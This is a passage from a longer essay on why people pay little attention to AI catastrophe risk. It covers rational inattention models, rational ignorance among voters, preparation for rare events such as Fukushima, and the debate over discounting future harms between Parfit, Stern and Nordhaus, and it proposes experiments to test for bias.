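No experiment seems to have tested whether a voluntary AI pledge reduces support for binding rules. Researchers could run one by adapting the nudge experiments. Everyone would read a short account of the 2026 incidents, and the researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

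- a control group that reads nothing more
- a group that reads a neutral description of a voluntary safety pledge
- a group that reads the same description and learns that the pledge has no penalties
- a group that reads about a voluntary pledge on an unrelated subject, such as children's use of social media

All four groups would then say how worried they were about AI, how much of the problem they thought companies had already dealt with, and whether they supported a law that would require outside audits and fine companies that refuse. Finally, they could send a message to their representative, which takes more effort than answering a question.

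If the AI pledge lowered support for the law, the other answers would help show why. Lower worry would suggest that people felt relieved. If people were as worried as before but thought companies had solved more of the problem, the better explanation would be that they believed enough progress had been made, especially if support recovered among those who learned that there were no penalties. A fall in support after the unrelated pledge would suggest that people had simply come to trust technology companies more.

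To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the nudge experiments (d = 0.30), a study would need about 175 people in each group. For an effect of d = 0.10, it would need about 1,570. Some Americans in the control group might already know about the White House accord, so it would be better to invent a realistic pledge and tell participants afterwards that it was invented.

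Testing petitions would require a separate experiment. Researchers could invite a random half of their participants to sign one, wait two weeks, and then ask everyone to write to their representative. They would have to compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, because the people who choose to sign are probably more likely to write anyway.

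## When paying little attention is rational

Someone who rarely thinks about AI catastrophe may have better uses for their time, although most of the explanations so far treat low concern about it as a failure of human psychology. The economic theory of rational inattention describes when inattention is reasonable. It assumes that information takes effort to process and that people attend to it only as far as it improves their decisions. By this standard, a person can be right to ignore an enormous danger, even if it would be disastrous for everyone to ignore it.

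### What attention costs and what it saves

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled people as acting on information they receive through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow internet connection. He wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to economic news, according to a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), *Rational Inattention*. In the theory, anyone can look up the news, and the only obstacle is the effort of taking it in.

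Suppose a translator doesn't know how much of her income AI will take away over the next few years. Her uncertainty has a variance s², which measures how widely the plausible answers spread around her best guess. By reading about AI she can reduce the variance to v, and she chooses v to minimize her total cost:

w·v + (c/2)·ln(s²/v)

The first term is the loss from deciding with poor information, where w measures how much decisions would improve with better information. The second is the effort of paying attention, scaled by c. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the variance takes the same effort.

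Lowering v slightly brings a benefit of w per unit and takes effort worth c/(2v) per unit. The effort per unit rises as v shrinks, so she should keep reading until the two are equal, at v = c/(2w). If w is no more than c/(2s²), even the first page takes more effort than it is worth, so she should read nothing and leave the variance at s².

With s² = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold for w is 0.1. If the translator is deciding whether to retrain, w might be 0.5. She should then reduce the variance to 0.2, for a total cost of 0.26, compared with 0.50 if she read nothing. Her retired neighbor is just as uncertain, but his plans would hardly change whatever he learned, so his w is 0.05. The formula gives v = 2 for him, more than his starting variance, so he should read nothing. His total cost is then 0.05, compared with 0.17 if he read as much as the translator.

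### A huge harm and no decision to make

In the version that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, w equals r·a², where r is how much harm a mistake of a given size does and a is how much the best action changes when the facts change. If the best action is the same whatever the facts are, a and w are both zero.

The size of the harm does not appear in the formula on its own. Suppose the neighbor hears that AI might kill everyone he knows. That possibility makes his prospects much worse, but by the same amount whether or not he reads further, so it gives him no reason to read. People sensibly check the chance of rain before a picnic and ignore the tracking data on asteroids, although an asteroid could do far more harm. The Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI was describing a w close to zero.

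The size of a danger matters to anyone who can affect the outcome. An official who could reduce the risk slightly has more reason to study a danger that could kill a billion people than one that could kill a thousand. A campaign that only makes the harm sound worse should therefore increase attention more among officials than among people who see nothing they can do. For the neighbor, a trustworthy one-page summary might work better. If it lowered c from 0.2 to 0.05, he would find it worthwhile to remove half of his uncertainty.

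People may also stop reading because they have already decided. In one of the review's examples, an employer who is confident enough that an applicant is good or bad decides without studying the application. A voter who is sure that AI companies need stricter rules gains little from another article about the danger, because it won't change their mind. The large majorities who support AI regulation in polls may therefore pay very little attention to AI.

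The formula is only a rough guide to extinction because it assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, while extinction either happens or doesn't. Sims wrote in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* that this assumption is justified for some decision problems but is often made where it is not. Even without it, information that could not change any decision has no practical value.

### Competition without emotion

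In the version above, people can give as much attention as they like, and each unit takes the same effort, so reading about AI doesn't affect how much they read about anything else. Sims's original version instead sets a strict limit on total attention, so hazards compete for it even if worry has no limit.

Suppose someone has two bits of attention to divide between AI and gas prices and is equally uncertain about both, with a variance of 1 for each. Each bit given to a subject cuts its variance to a quarter of what it was. The best division makes w·v, the usefulness of information about a subject times its remaining variance, equal for the two subjects, unless one of them gets no attention. The table shows how the best division changes as w for gas prices rises and w for AI stays at 1.

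| w for gas prices | Bits spent on AI | Variance left, AI | Variance left, gas prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |

In the last row, AI gets no attention, even though it has become no less dangerous or uncertain. The person might still report being very worried about it. This would fit the pandemic research, in which attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

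Real people are probably somewhere between the two versions. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that attention may take more effort as people tire. If so, a rise in gas prices would draw more attention away from AI in people who were already busy than in people with a free evening.

### One vote among ten million

Political scientists had a similar idea, known as rational ignorance, long before Sims. In his 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote almost never decides an election. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Voter participation and costs of elections* quotes his claim that for a great many citizens, "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information".

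Suppose one of two candidates has an AI policy that would be worth $1,000 more to each of 10 million citizens, and working out which one takes $20 worth of effort. If a single vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, voting for the right candidate instead of the wrong one is worth a hundredth of a cent to the voter, so each voter does better by staying uninformed. But if they all stay uninformed and the wrong candidate wins, each loses $1,000 and saves only $20 worth of effort.

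Downs saw this problem too. In another passage from the book, which DBx (2017) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, he concluded that when everyone avoids the effort of becoming informed, the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed." People benefit from a well-informed electorate even if they did nothing to inform themselves, so too few make the effort.

The calculation changes for voters who care about other people. The same vote has a one in 10 million chance of giving 10 million people $1,000 each, which is worth $1,000 on average. For someone who valued other people's gains as much as their own, that would easily justify $20 of effort. Downs's argument explains the ignorance of selfish voters better than that of altruistic ones, though even an altruist's vote would be worth far less in an uncompetitive election.

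A 2016 model by Matějka and Guido Tabellini, described in the review, assumes that voters pay most attention to issues where they have a lot at stake. In the model, politicians respond by courting small groups with strong preferences and spending too little on things that benefit everybody a little. This could help explain why AI data centers have provoked more local opposition than the risk of AI catastrophe. A family next to a proposed site has its own electricity bill to think about and a town council that might listen.

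### An empty emergency manual

Even people whose job is to prevent disasters may prepare very little for unlikely ones. In *Lack of preparation for rare events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) model people who must divide limited attention between planning for normal times and for a rare event. Thinking about the rare event is less likely to be useful, so they think about it less.

The best division of attention makes the expected losses from bad decisions, weighted by probability, equal in normal times and in the rare event. If the rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times, the losses from bad decisions will therefore be a thousand times as large when it happens. If it is unlikely enough, people should not prepare for it at all. So an organization that runs well every day may be completely unprepared for a crisis, and outsiders can learn little from its daily performance about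 how it would cope.

Their earlier working paper, *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), applies the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut the power, workers needed to vent a reactor to relieve the pressure. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, so they improvised through the night, but a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building the next day. People could have imagined the danger. An earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and someone had brought this up at a 2009 safety meeting that several officials from the plant's owner attended.

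Fukushima illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it, because Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose the case after the disaster. Other plants' manuals may have had similar gaps that never mattered, or their managers may have prepared well for equally unlikely events.

In the simplest form of the model, people prepare as much as society would want, but they prepare too little once there is a limit to what they can lose. A company worth $1 billion loses $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to think about how to keep a $200 billion disaster down to $2 billion. An AI company that could cause a catastrophe is in the same position, and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

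Governments can respond by requiring preparation. The review mentions that American law requires each systemically important financial institution to write a "living will", a plan for closing it down in an orderly way if it fails. A similar rule could require AI companies to write a plan for what to do if they lose control of a model. Voters would not need to learn how AI works, but enough of them would have to support the rule for legislators to pass it.

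Officials may also neglect a danger because their colleagues do. In the working paper, people think even less about the rare event when they want to act as others do. For example, a legislator gains little from drafting an AI emergency plan that no committee will adopt.

### Knowing what to ignore

A person has to know something about a subject before they can rationally decide that it isn't worth attention. The neighbor ignored AI because he thought nothing he learned would change his plans. If he was wrong, he probably won't find out, because he doesn't read about AI.

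People who are too sure of themselves can fall into the same trap. With the translator's figures, she should pay no attention if the variance is 0.2 or less. If she wrongly believes that AI can't affect her work, she might put the variance at 0.1 when a reasonable figure would be 1. She will then read nothing and keep her mistaken belief. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken starting beliefs can do more damage in their model than in others, because such beliefs also distort what people choose to learn.

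They claim only that people behave as if they had solved these equations, because practice has taught them what is worth noticing. A driver knows where to look for road signs, and a recruiter who reads hundreds of applications a day knows which lines to check. But in another of the review's driving examples, the car in front bursts a tire and spins out of control, and the driver behind is unlikely to pick out just the right information. The theory therefore fits repeated choices best and new, one-time decisions worst, and people have had no practice at deciding how much attention to give human extinction.

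One solution that takes little time is to revisit a subject occasionally. Someone could spend an hour a year checking whether AI now affects any decision they face, and ignore it for the rest of the year if it does not. Another is to rely on people whose job is to pay attention, such as newspaper editors or trusted officials, though this works only if they are not ignoring the subject too.

### Measuring the value and the cost

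An economist can attribute a person's ignoring AI to a low w or a high c, and their reading about it every night to a high w or a low c. Because these values can be chosen to fit either behavior, they don't explain it. As Caplin (2016) describes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, the underlying problem is that ordinary data on people's choices mix up what they want with what they notice.

Wyss and colleagues found that recent extreme weather made no overall difference to people's attention to carbon figures. A defender of the model could easily explain this or any other result. The defender could say that a flood doesn't make the figures any more useful or, if people had looked longer, that the flood had increased people's uncertainty.

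The solution is to change w or c and see whether attention changes. The review describes laboratory experiments in which people earned rewards for correctly answering questions about red and blue balls on a screen. Their attention changed with the stakes, as the theory predicts, but the logarithmic cost fit some of their choices poorly. The standard formula does not account for how much harder it is to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90.

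Tests on real hazards are rare, and the clearest involve economic ones. In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Roth and colleagues, some people learned that a recession would put them at greater risk of unemployment than they had thought. They became more interested in an expert forecast of whether a recession was coming, which fits the model well because the forecast had become more useful to them. People's expectations about inflation also adjusted faster in the turbulent 1970s than in the calmer decades that followed. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) uses this kind of model to estimate the level of inflation above which people pay closer attention.

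Other evidence contradicts the theory. Investors log in to their accounts less often after the stock market falls and when it is unusually volatile, which is when information should be most valuable. People are also more likely to check their bank balance when they expect good news. Economists call this the ostrich effect. If it applies to AI, some people avoid the subject to manage their fear rather than to save effort.

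*Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025) provides the closest test for environmental hazards, by comparing countries. The researchers measured exposure to natural disasters over the past 20 years by deaths, the number of people affected and economic impact. In countries with more exposure, people's attention to the environment today depended more on how variable the climate had been for their ancestors. But disasters could also increase attention just by making the environment more noticeable, and the researchers say this result extends the intuition behind their model but is not formally implied by it.

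Nobody seems to have tested the theory on AI catastrophe. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that a regulator will read and answer their comments on a proposed AI safety rule, then record who opens an article about the risk. The theory predicts that this half will be more likely to open it, even if both halves are equally worried. Economists have measured attention this way in a field experiment, by sending employers job applications from invented people and recording whether the employers opened the linked résumés.

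### When AI changes quickly

Rapid progress makes the future harder to predict, which raises s² and should increase attention. If the retired neighbor's variance rises from 1 to 4, the threshold for w falls from 0.1 to 0.025. His w of 0.05 is now above the threshold, so he should read enough to reduce the variance to 2. But if w is zero, no amount of uncertainty makes reading worthwhile.

Rapid progress also makes knowledge go out of date. Suppose the translator's w of 0.5 came from using what she learned for five years, at 0.1 a year. If that knowledge becomes useless after one year, w falls to the threshold of 0.1, and she should stop reading. If the variance also rises to 4, she should read enough to remove three-quarters of it. So faster change can increase or reduce attention, depending on whether it adds to people's uncertainty faster than it makes their knowledge obsolete. Knowledge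 about how governments regulate dangerous technology probably lasts longer than knowledge about the latest chatbot.

A short timeline raises w for some people but not others. It makes information more useful to a student choosing a career this year, and to anyone who gives distant harm less weight. It also raises w now for a legislator, because a safety law would be useless if it passed after companies lost control of their models. It makes no difference to someone who thinks catastrophe is unavoidable, because their w is already zero.

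Officials also have more reason to prepare in advance if they will have no time to learn during a crisis. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's working paper, being able to learn after the event begins has the same effect as being less uncertain beforehand. If officials could gain one bit of information during a slow crisis, their advance planning would have to deal with only a quarter of the variance it would face if the crisis moved too fast for them to learn anything.

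Waiting for a first disaster to show what to do may not work well either. *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) models people who rationally ignore very unlikely events. When one happens, they become more uncertain, which makes it harder to decide what to prepare for next. If serious AI incidents came only months apart, governments might still be arguing about the first when the second occurred.

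## Whether caring less about distant harm is a mistake

Someone who has studied a danger still has to decide how much it matters, and a harm in the distant future may reasonably matter less. When the British government decides which projects to fund, it gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. Whether people are mistaken to do something similar depends on their reasons and on how far away the harm is.

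### Why a later harm might count for less

A person might give a future harm less weight for any of these reasons:

- pure time preference: the harm comes later, and that alone makes it matter less to them
- growth: the people it affects will be richer, so losing a given sum will hurt them less
- hazard: something may prevent the harm, or nobody may be left to suffer it
- rescue: somebody else may solve the problem first
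- partiality: the harm will fall on strangers instead of on themselves or their family

Pure time preference is the only reason for caring less about later harm that is about time itself. The other reasons tend to get stronger as a harm gets further away, but not always. Future people might be poorer than we are, and an old dam is more likely to fail within a century than within a year.

### The Ramsey rule

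Economists usually work out a discount rate with a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Aversion to inequality, η, determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. To a person who consumes twice as much, the dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

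With pure time preference of 1 percent, η of 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4 percent a year. Three-quarters of that comes from growth rather than impatience. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 for η and 2 percent for growth, then adds 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 3.5 percent.

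Economic growth is a good reason to discount future losses of money, since a dollar matters less to richer people, but it doesn't justify discounting deaths in the same way, because richer people don't lose less by dying. British officials currently leave growth out when they discount effects on health, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent, according to Freeman and Groom (2026) in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Freeman and Groom would prefer to use the standard rate and assume that the money value of health rises by about 2 percent a year, which has almost the same effect.

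A catastrophe could also make growth negative. If consumption fell by 2 percent a year, the discount rate in the example would be 1 − 1.5 × 2, or −2 percent, and a dollar would be worth more to the impoverished survivors than to us. For similar reasons, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5 percent, instead of their standard 3 percent, for projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. Their review was independent, and its recommendations are not government policy.

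### Five years, fifty years and a hundred

A harm t years from now gets 1/(1 + r)^t of the weight of the same harm today, where r is the annual discount rate. The table compares the 4 percent rate with a low and a high rate from the debate over climate policy.

| Discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 93% | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 4% | 82% | 68% | 14% | 2% |
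| 5% | 78% | 61% | 9% | 0.8% |

Climate damage in 2126 counts for about 30 times as much at a discount rate of 1.4 percent as at 5 percent, but the choice of rate makes little difference to how much a catastrophe in 2031 counts. AI timelines vary, but anyone who expects a catastrophe within a decade cannot use ordinary discounting to justify much indifference to it.

To give a harm five years away only a tenth of the weight it would have today, a person would need to discount the future by 58 percent a year. At that rate, they should also choose $100 today over $900 in five years, and they would not save for retirement. Believing the chance of the catastrophe is 1 percent instead of 10 percent reduces its weight just as much, without implying such strange choices about money. So people who hear that AI may kill everyone by 2035 and are unmoved probably doubt that it will happen or that they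 can do anything about it.

Discounting affects how bad an early extinction would be, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Suppose every future year of human life would be as good as this one. With a pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year, the whole future is worth about 1,000 such years (1 divided by 0.001). At 1.5 percent, it is worth about 67. Two people could therefore agree on the date and probability of extinction while one thought it 15 times as bad as the other did. Even at the higher rate, though, the loss would equal about 67 years of life for all of humanity.

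### Parfit's case against discounting for time

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, argued that pure time preference is indefensible as a moral principle. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit put the figure at over a billion, but the usual formula gives the lower number.) Nothing about the later victims seems to justify giving their deaths so little weight.

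He accepted that people often have good reasons to be less concerned about distant effects, but thought they should state those reasons separately. For example, someone might care less about radiation escaping in 400 years because doctors will probably have found a remedy by then. That is a claim about how many people will die, and it could be false. A person who simply discounted the harm by 5 percent a year might never notice that no one was working on a remedy.

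He makes the same point with an example about compensation. If a policy will cause birth defects in 20 years, a government can invest a small sum now that will grow enough to compensate the victims. Compensating victims next year would require almost the full sum today. Later injuries are therefore cheaper to compensate, but only if the government really will pay. This reason for discounting does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

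Parfit also considered the worry that, without discounting, the present generation would have to sacrifice almost everything for the enormous number of people who might come later. He thought the right response was to limit how much any generation has to give up. A discount rate is a bad substitute for such a limit because it favors preventing a small disaster soon over a large one later, even when both cost the same to prevent.

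Parfit's last argument compared time with space. The people we owe most to usually live near us, yet no one thinks we should discount harm by distance at "n percent per yard."

### Stern and Nordhaus

The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, took nearly the same view as Parfit. It accepted pure time preference only to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, and set it at 0.1 percent a year. With η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, this gives an overall discount rate of 1.4 percent, the figure in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). The review called for large, immediate cuts in emissions.

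A pure time preference of 0.1 percent, if treated as a yearly risk of extinction, implies a 9.5 percent chance that humanity will die out within a century. The *Stern Review* described even this risk as seemingly high. A rate of 1.5 percent would imply a 78 percent chance, so an economist who uses a rate like that must have a reason other than extinction risk.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that the review's conclusions came from its discount rate and not from new science. He tested this with his own model of the economy and the climate. With a rate of pure time preference starting at 3 percent, the best carbon price in 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he lowered that rate to 0.1 percent and changed nothing else, the carbon price rose to $159.

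But when he reran the model with pure time preference still at 0.1 percent and η raised to 2.25, the price fell back to about $20. In the Ramsey rule, impatience and aversion to inequality can substitute for each other. If growth is 2 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent can come from δ of 3 percent and η of 1, or from δ of zero and η of 2.5. So someone could agree with Parfit about time and still favor modest cuts in emissions, because they don't want people today to pay to benefit much richer descendants. Nordhaus noted that, on the review's own assumptions, average consumption would rise from about $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

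Nordhaus preferred discount rates that match what people earn on investments and how much they save. The *Stern Review* had already rejected this approach. When people save, they are mostly moving money from one part of their own lives to another, and they know they may die before they can spend it. Their choices therefore don't show what they think they owe to people born in 2150. The dispute was still going in 2021, when Millner and Heal's *Choosing the Future* described market prices and ethics as the two main ways of choosing a rate.

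The best argument against a near-zero discount rate is that it gives so much weight to remote possibilities. Nordhaus imagined scientists discovering a quirk of the climate that would cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that, under the review's assumptions, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today to remove the quirk, or about $1 trillion if there were only a 10 percent chance that it existed. He worried that governments with such low rates might start wars over "speculative futuristic technologies three centuries ahead."

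Discounting at Nordhaus's rates makes the case for spending heavily to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2300 much weaker. It would barely affect the case for preventing one in 2031, because a harm that close keeps most of its weight even at those rates. Economic growth is also a weaker reason to discount an AI catastrophe than to discount climate damage, since greater wealth would make a 14 percent loss of income easier to bear but would not help people who had been killed.

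The *Stern Review* adds a technical reason not to apply the Ramsey rule to catastrophe. The rule measures the value of small changes, such as one new power station, to an economy growing along a given path. A disaster that ended growth would put the economy on a different path, and comparing the two paths requires adding up how well people's lives would go on each.

### The chance that the harm never comes

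Hazard is the least controversial reason for discounting. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows might arrive and eat them all. If the crows have the same chance of arriving each day, the bird should discount the raspberries at a constant rate equal to that chance.

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that if the yearly risk of losing a reward is constant but unknown, a sensible person would use a high discount rate for the near future and a lower one for later years. If the risk is equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent, the average risk in the first year is 11 percent. But a reward that has lasted ten years probably has the lower risk, so the average for the eleventh year is only about 4 percent. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution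 with an average of k, the weight of a reward after t years is 1/(1 + kt), the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting. At k = 0.04, a reward keeps 83 percent of its weight after 5 years and 20 percent after 100 years. At a constant rate of 4 percent, it would keep only 2 percent after 100 years.

So a falling discount rate doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational. People may also be less impatient than they look. In an experiment reported in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants thought they were less likely to receive a reward the longer they had to wait. Those whose confidence fell fastest also tended to discount delayed rewards most.

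With a harm, the equivalent of the crows is anything that would prevent it, such as a technical solution or a treaty. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody solves the problem of controlling advanced AI, a catastrophe due in five years has a 77 percent chance of still being a threat when the date arrives, and one due in 50 years has an 8 percent chance. Expecting a rescue is therefore a much better reason to be calm about 2076 than about 2031. But the yearly chance would fall if the people who might have found a solution all expected a rescue and left the work to others.

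Anyone who discounts for hazard also has to avoid counting it twice. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036, after allowing for the chance that somebody prevents it, a listener shouldn't reduce the 10 percent again for the same reason. The risk of extinction from AI is a reason to care slightly less about other distant harms, but not about the extinction itself. Someone who accepts the forecast should give climate damage in 2100 about 90 percent of the weight it would otherwise have, since there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be around to suffer it.

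### Partiality to nearer generations

Most people see nothing wrong with parents caring more about their own children than about strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that the Stern Review ignored this kind of ethics, which they trace to David Hume. If people may favor those close to them, perhaps the present generation may favor its children over its great-great-grandchildren.

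Parfit replied that this kind of discounting should level off, because it makes no sense to care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. He also thought it should not apply to grave harms. A government that expected its nuclear tests to kill several people, for instance, could not excuse itself by moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, defends partiality against both replies. He accepts that the discount rate should fall over time but sees no problem in that. He rejects the claim about grave harms because most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger, even to save five others.

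Mogensen also finds limits to partiality. Our descendants get extra weight because they are related to us. As the relation fades, their weight should fall to that of living strangers, but never below it. A constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year breaks this rule. Over 500 years it makes one person alive today count for as much as 1,710 descendants, so anyone who accepts it should also value one of their own over 1,710 living strangers. Partiality also gives no reason to favor strangers alive now over strangers in the future. A Canadian who can help poor people in Bangladesh either today or in 2100 may be equally unrelated to both groups.

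He suggests that this second limit matters less when the whole world decides together, as it might on climate change. Although most of the next generation are strangers to any one person, they are all children of people alive now, so humanity as a whole could have a reason to favor them that no individual has.

Partiality toward the people close to us is a weak excuse for ignoring an AI catastrophe expected soon, because the catastrophe would kill those people too. A parent who cares only about their own family has nearly as much reason to fear extinction in 2031 as someone who cares equally about everyone, though the parent would be less troubled by the loss of people who might have lived in 2500. Partiality matters more for smaller disasters, which might happen entirely in other countries.

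### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

All these reasons could lead thoughtful people to different discount rates, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of bias. If a person's choices change only because time has passed, that is stronger evidence of bias.

Dasgupta and Maskin take an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, they are inclined to put it off, even though it will then take an hour longer.

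Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse a preference as a date approaches. Suppose someone must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, and discounts future work by 1/(1 + kt), with t in days and k = 0.02. On February 1, the seven hours are 59 days away and feel like 7/2.18, or 3.21 hours. The eight hours are 73 days away and feel like 8/2.46, or 3.25 hours, so the earlier date seems slightly better. On April 1, the seven hours feel like seven, while the eight hours, now 14 days away, feel like 6.25, so the later date seems better. A person with a constant discount rate would never switch like this, because two weeks of delay would always reduce the later task by the same proportion.

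The equivalent for AI would be a government that decides in 2026 to require safety audits from 2028, because starting then would cost the least, and then in 2028 postpones them to 2030 at greater cost. If it has learned nothing new, it is failing by its own standards, whether Stern or Nordhaus is right about how much to discount the future.

Sozou's argument doesn't excuse this behavior. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it predicts the opposite, because a task that hasn't gone away by late March has proved more durable than it might have been, so the taxpayer should be even more determined to do it on April 1. They also distinguish two things that researchers call hyperbolic discounting: using a lower rate for choices about the far future than about the near future, and changing one's mind about the same choice as it gets closer. Sozou's argument explains only the first.

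Some reversals are sensible, though. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush whose fruit is more nourishing but will probably ripen later. Either might ripen early. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because it might get a large meal soon. As the days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of early fruit shrinks at both bushes, but the bird loses more at the blackberry bush because the meal there is bigger. Eventually it does better by switching to the raspberries. Evolution could have given animals and people an urge to switch that usually serves them well but misleads them when the dates are fixed, as with taxes.

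A reversal is therefore evidence of bias only if the dates are certain and the person has learned nothing relevant in the meantime. If someone stops supporting an AI safety rule because a new technique has made it unnecessary, they are responding to new information.

### A test for bias

Researchers could first test whether delay helps explain people's low concern. They would describe a disaster that has a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, and ask participants how much they would pay once, today, to prevent it. They would randomly assign each participant a disaster 5, 10 or 50 years away, caused by either an AI failure or a pandemic. They would tell participants that nobody else was going to prevent it and that the victims would be strangers. Afterwards, they would ask participants how likely they had actually believed the disaster was.

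If people paid less to prevent the AI failure than the pandemic at the same date, delay could not explain the difference, whatever their discount rate. If they also thought the AI failure less likely, doubt would be the best explanation. If they thought the two equally likely, doubt could not explain the difference either, though people might still have other reasons for it, such as a greater dread of disease.

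The answers would also show how steeply people discount. At 4 percent a year, a group that paid an average of $82 to prevent the disaster in 5 years should pay about $68 for the one in 10 years and $14 for the one in 50. If the 10-year group paid only $5, the implied rate would be about 75 percent a year. The usual reasons for discounting don't come close to justifying a rate that high, especially since the description has ruled out most of them. But people could apply such a rate consistently, so the researchers would need a second experiment to look for reversals.

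This study would use real money and last several months. In January, participants would choose between giving $40 of their payment to an AI safety project on June 1 and giving $44 to it on July 1. The researchers would top up the smaller gift so that the project received the same amount at the same time either way. On June 1, participants would get an unexpected chance to choose again. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) also used a longitudinal design to test hyperbolic discounting, though with delayed rewards.

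Some people would change their minds at random, so the direction of the changes matters. If 10 percent switched from June to July and 10 percent from July to June, there would be no sign of bias. If 25 percent switched to July and 10 percent to June, something would have made the earlier payment less attractive as it got closer. The researchers would then have to rule out new information and money trouble as causes. They could ask participants in both months how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how useful they thought the project was, and whether they could easily spare $40. If the shift toward July was just as large among people whose answers had not changed, impatience would be the most likely cause.

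A third choice would show whether the problem was specific to AI. Some participants, chosen at random, would make the same decisions about a gift to a flood-defense project. If they postponed as often as the AI donors, the problem would be an ordinary tendency to put off costs, which a binding commitment in January could overcome. If only the AI donors postponed, the researchers would need to look for something about AI that made people reluctant to pay when the time came.
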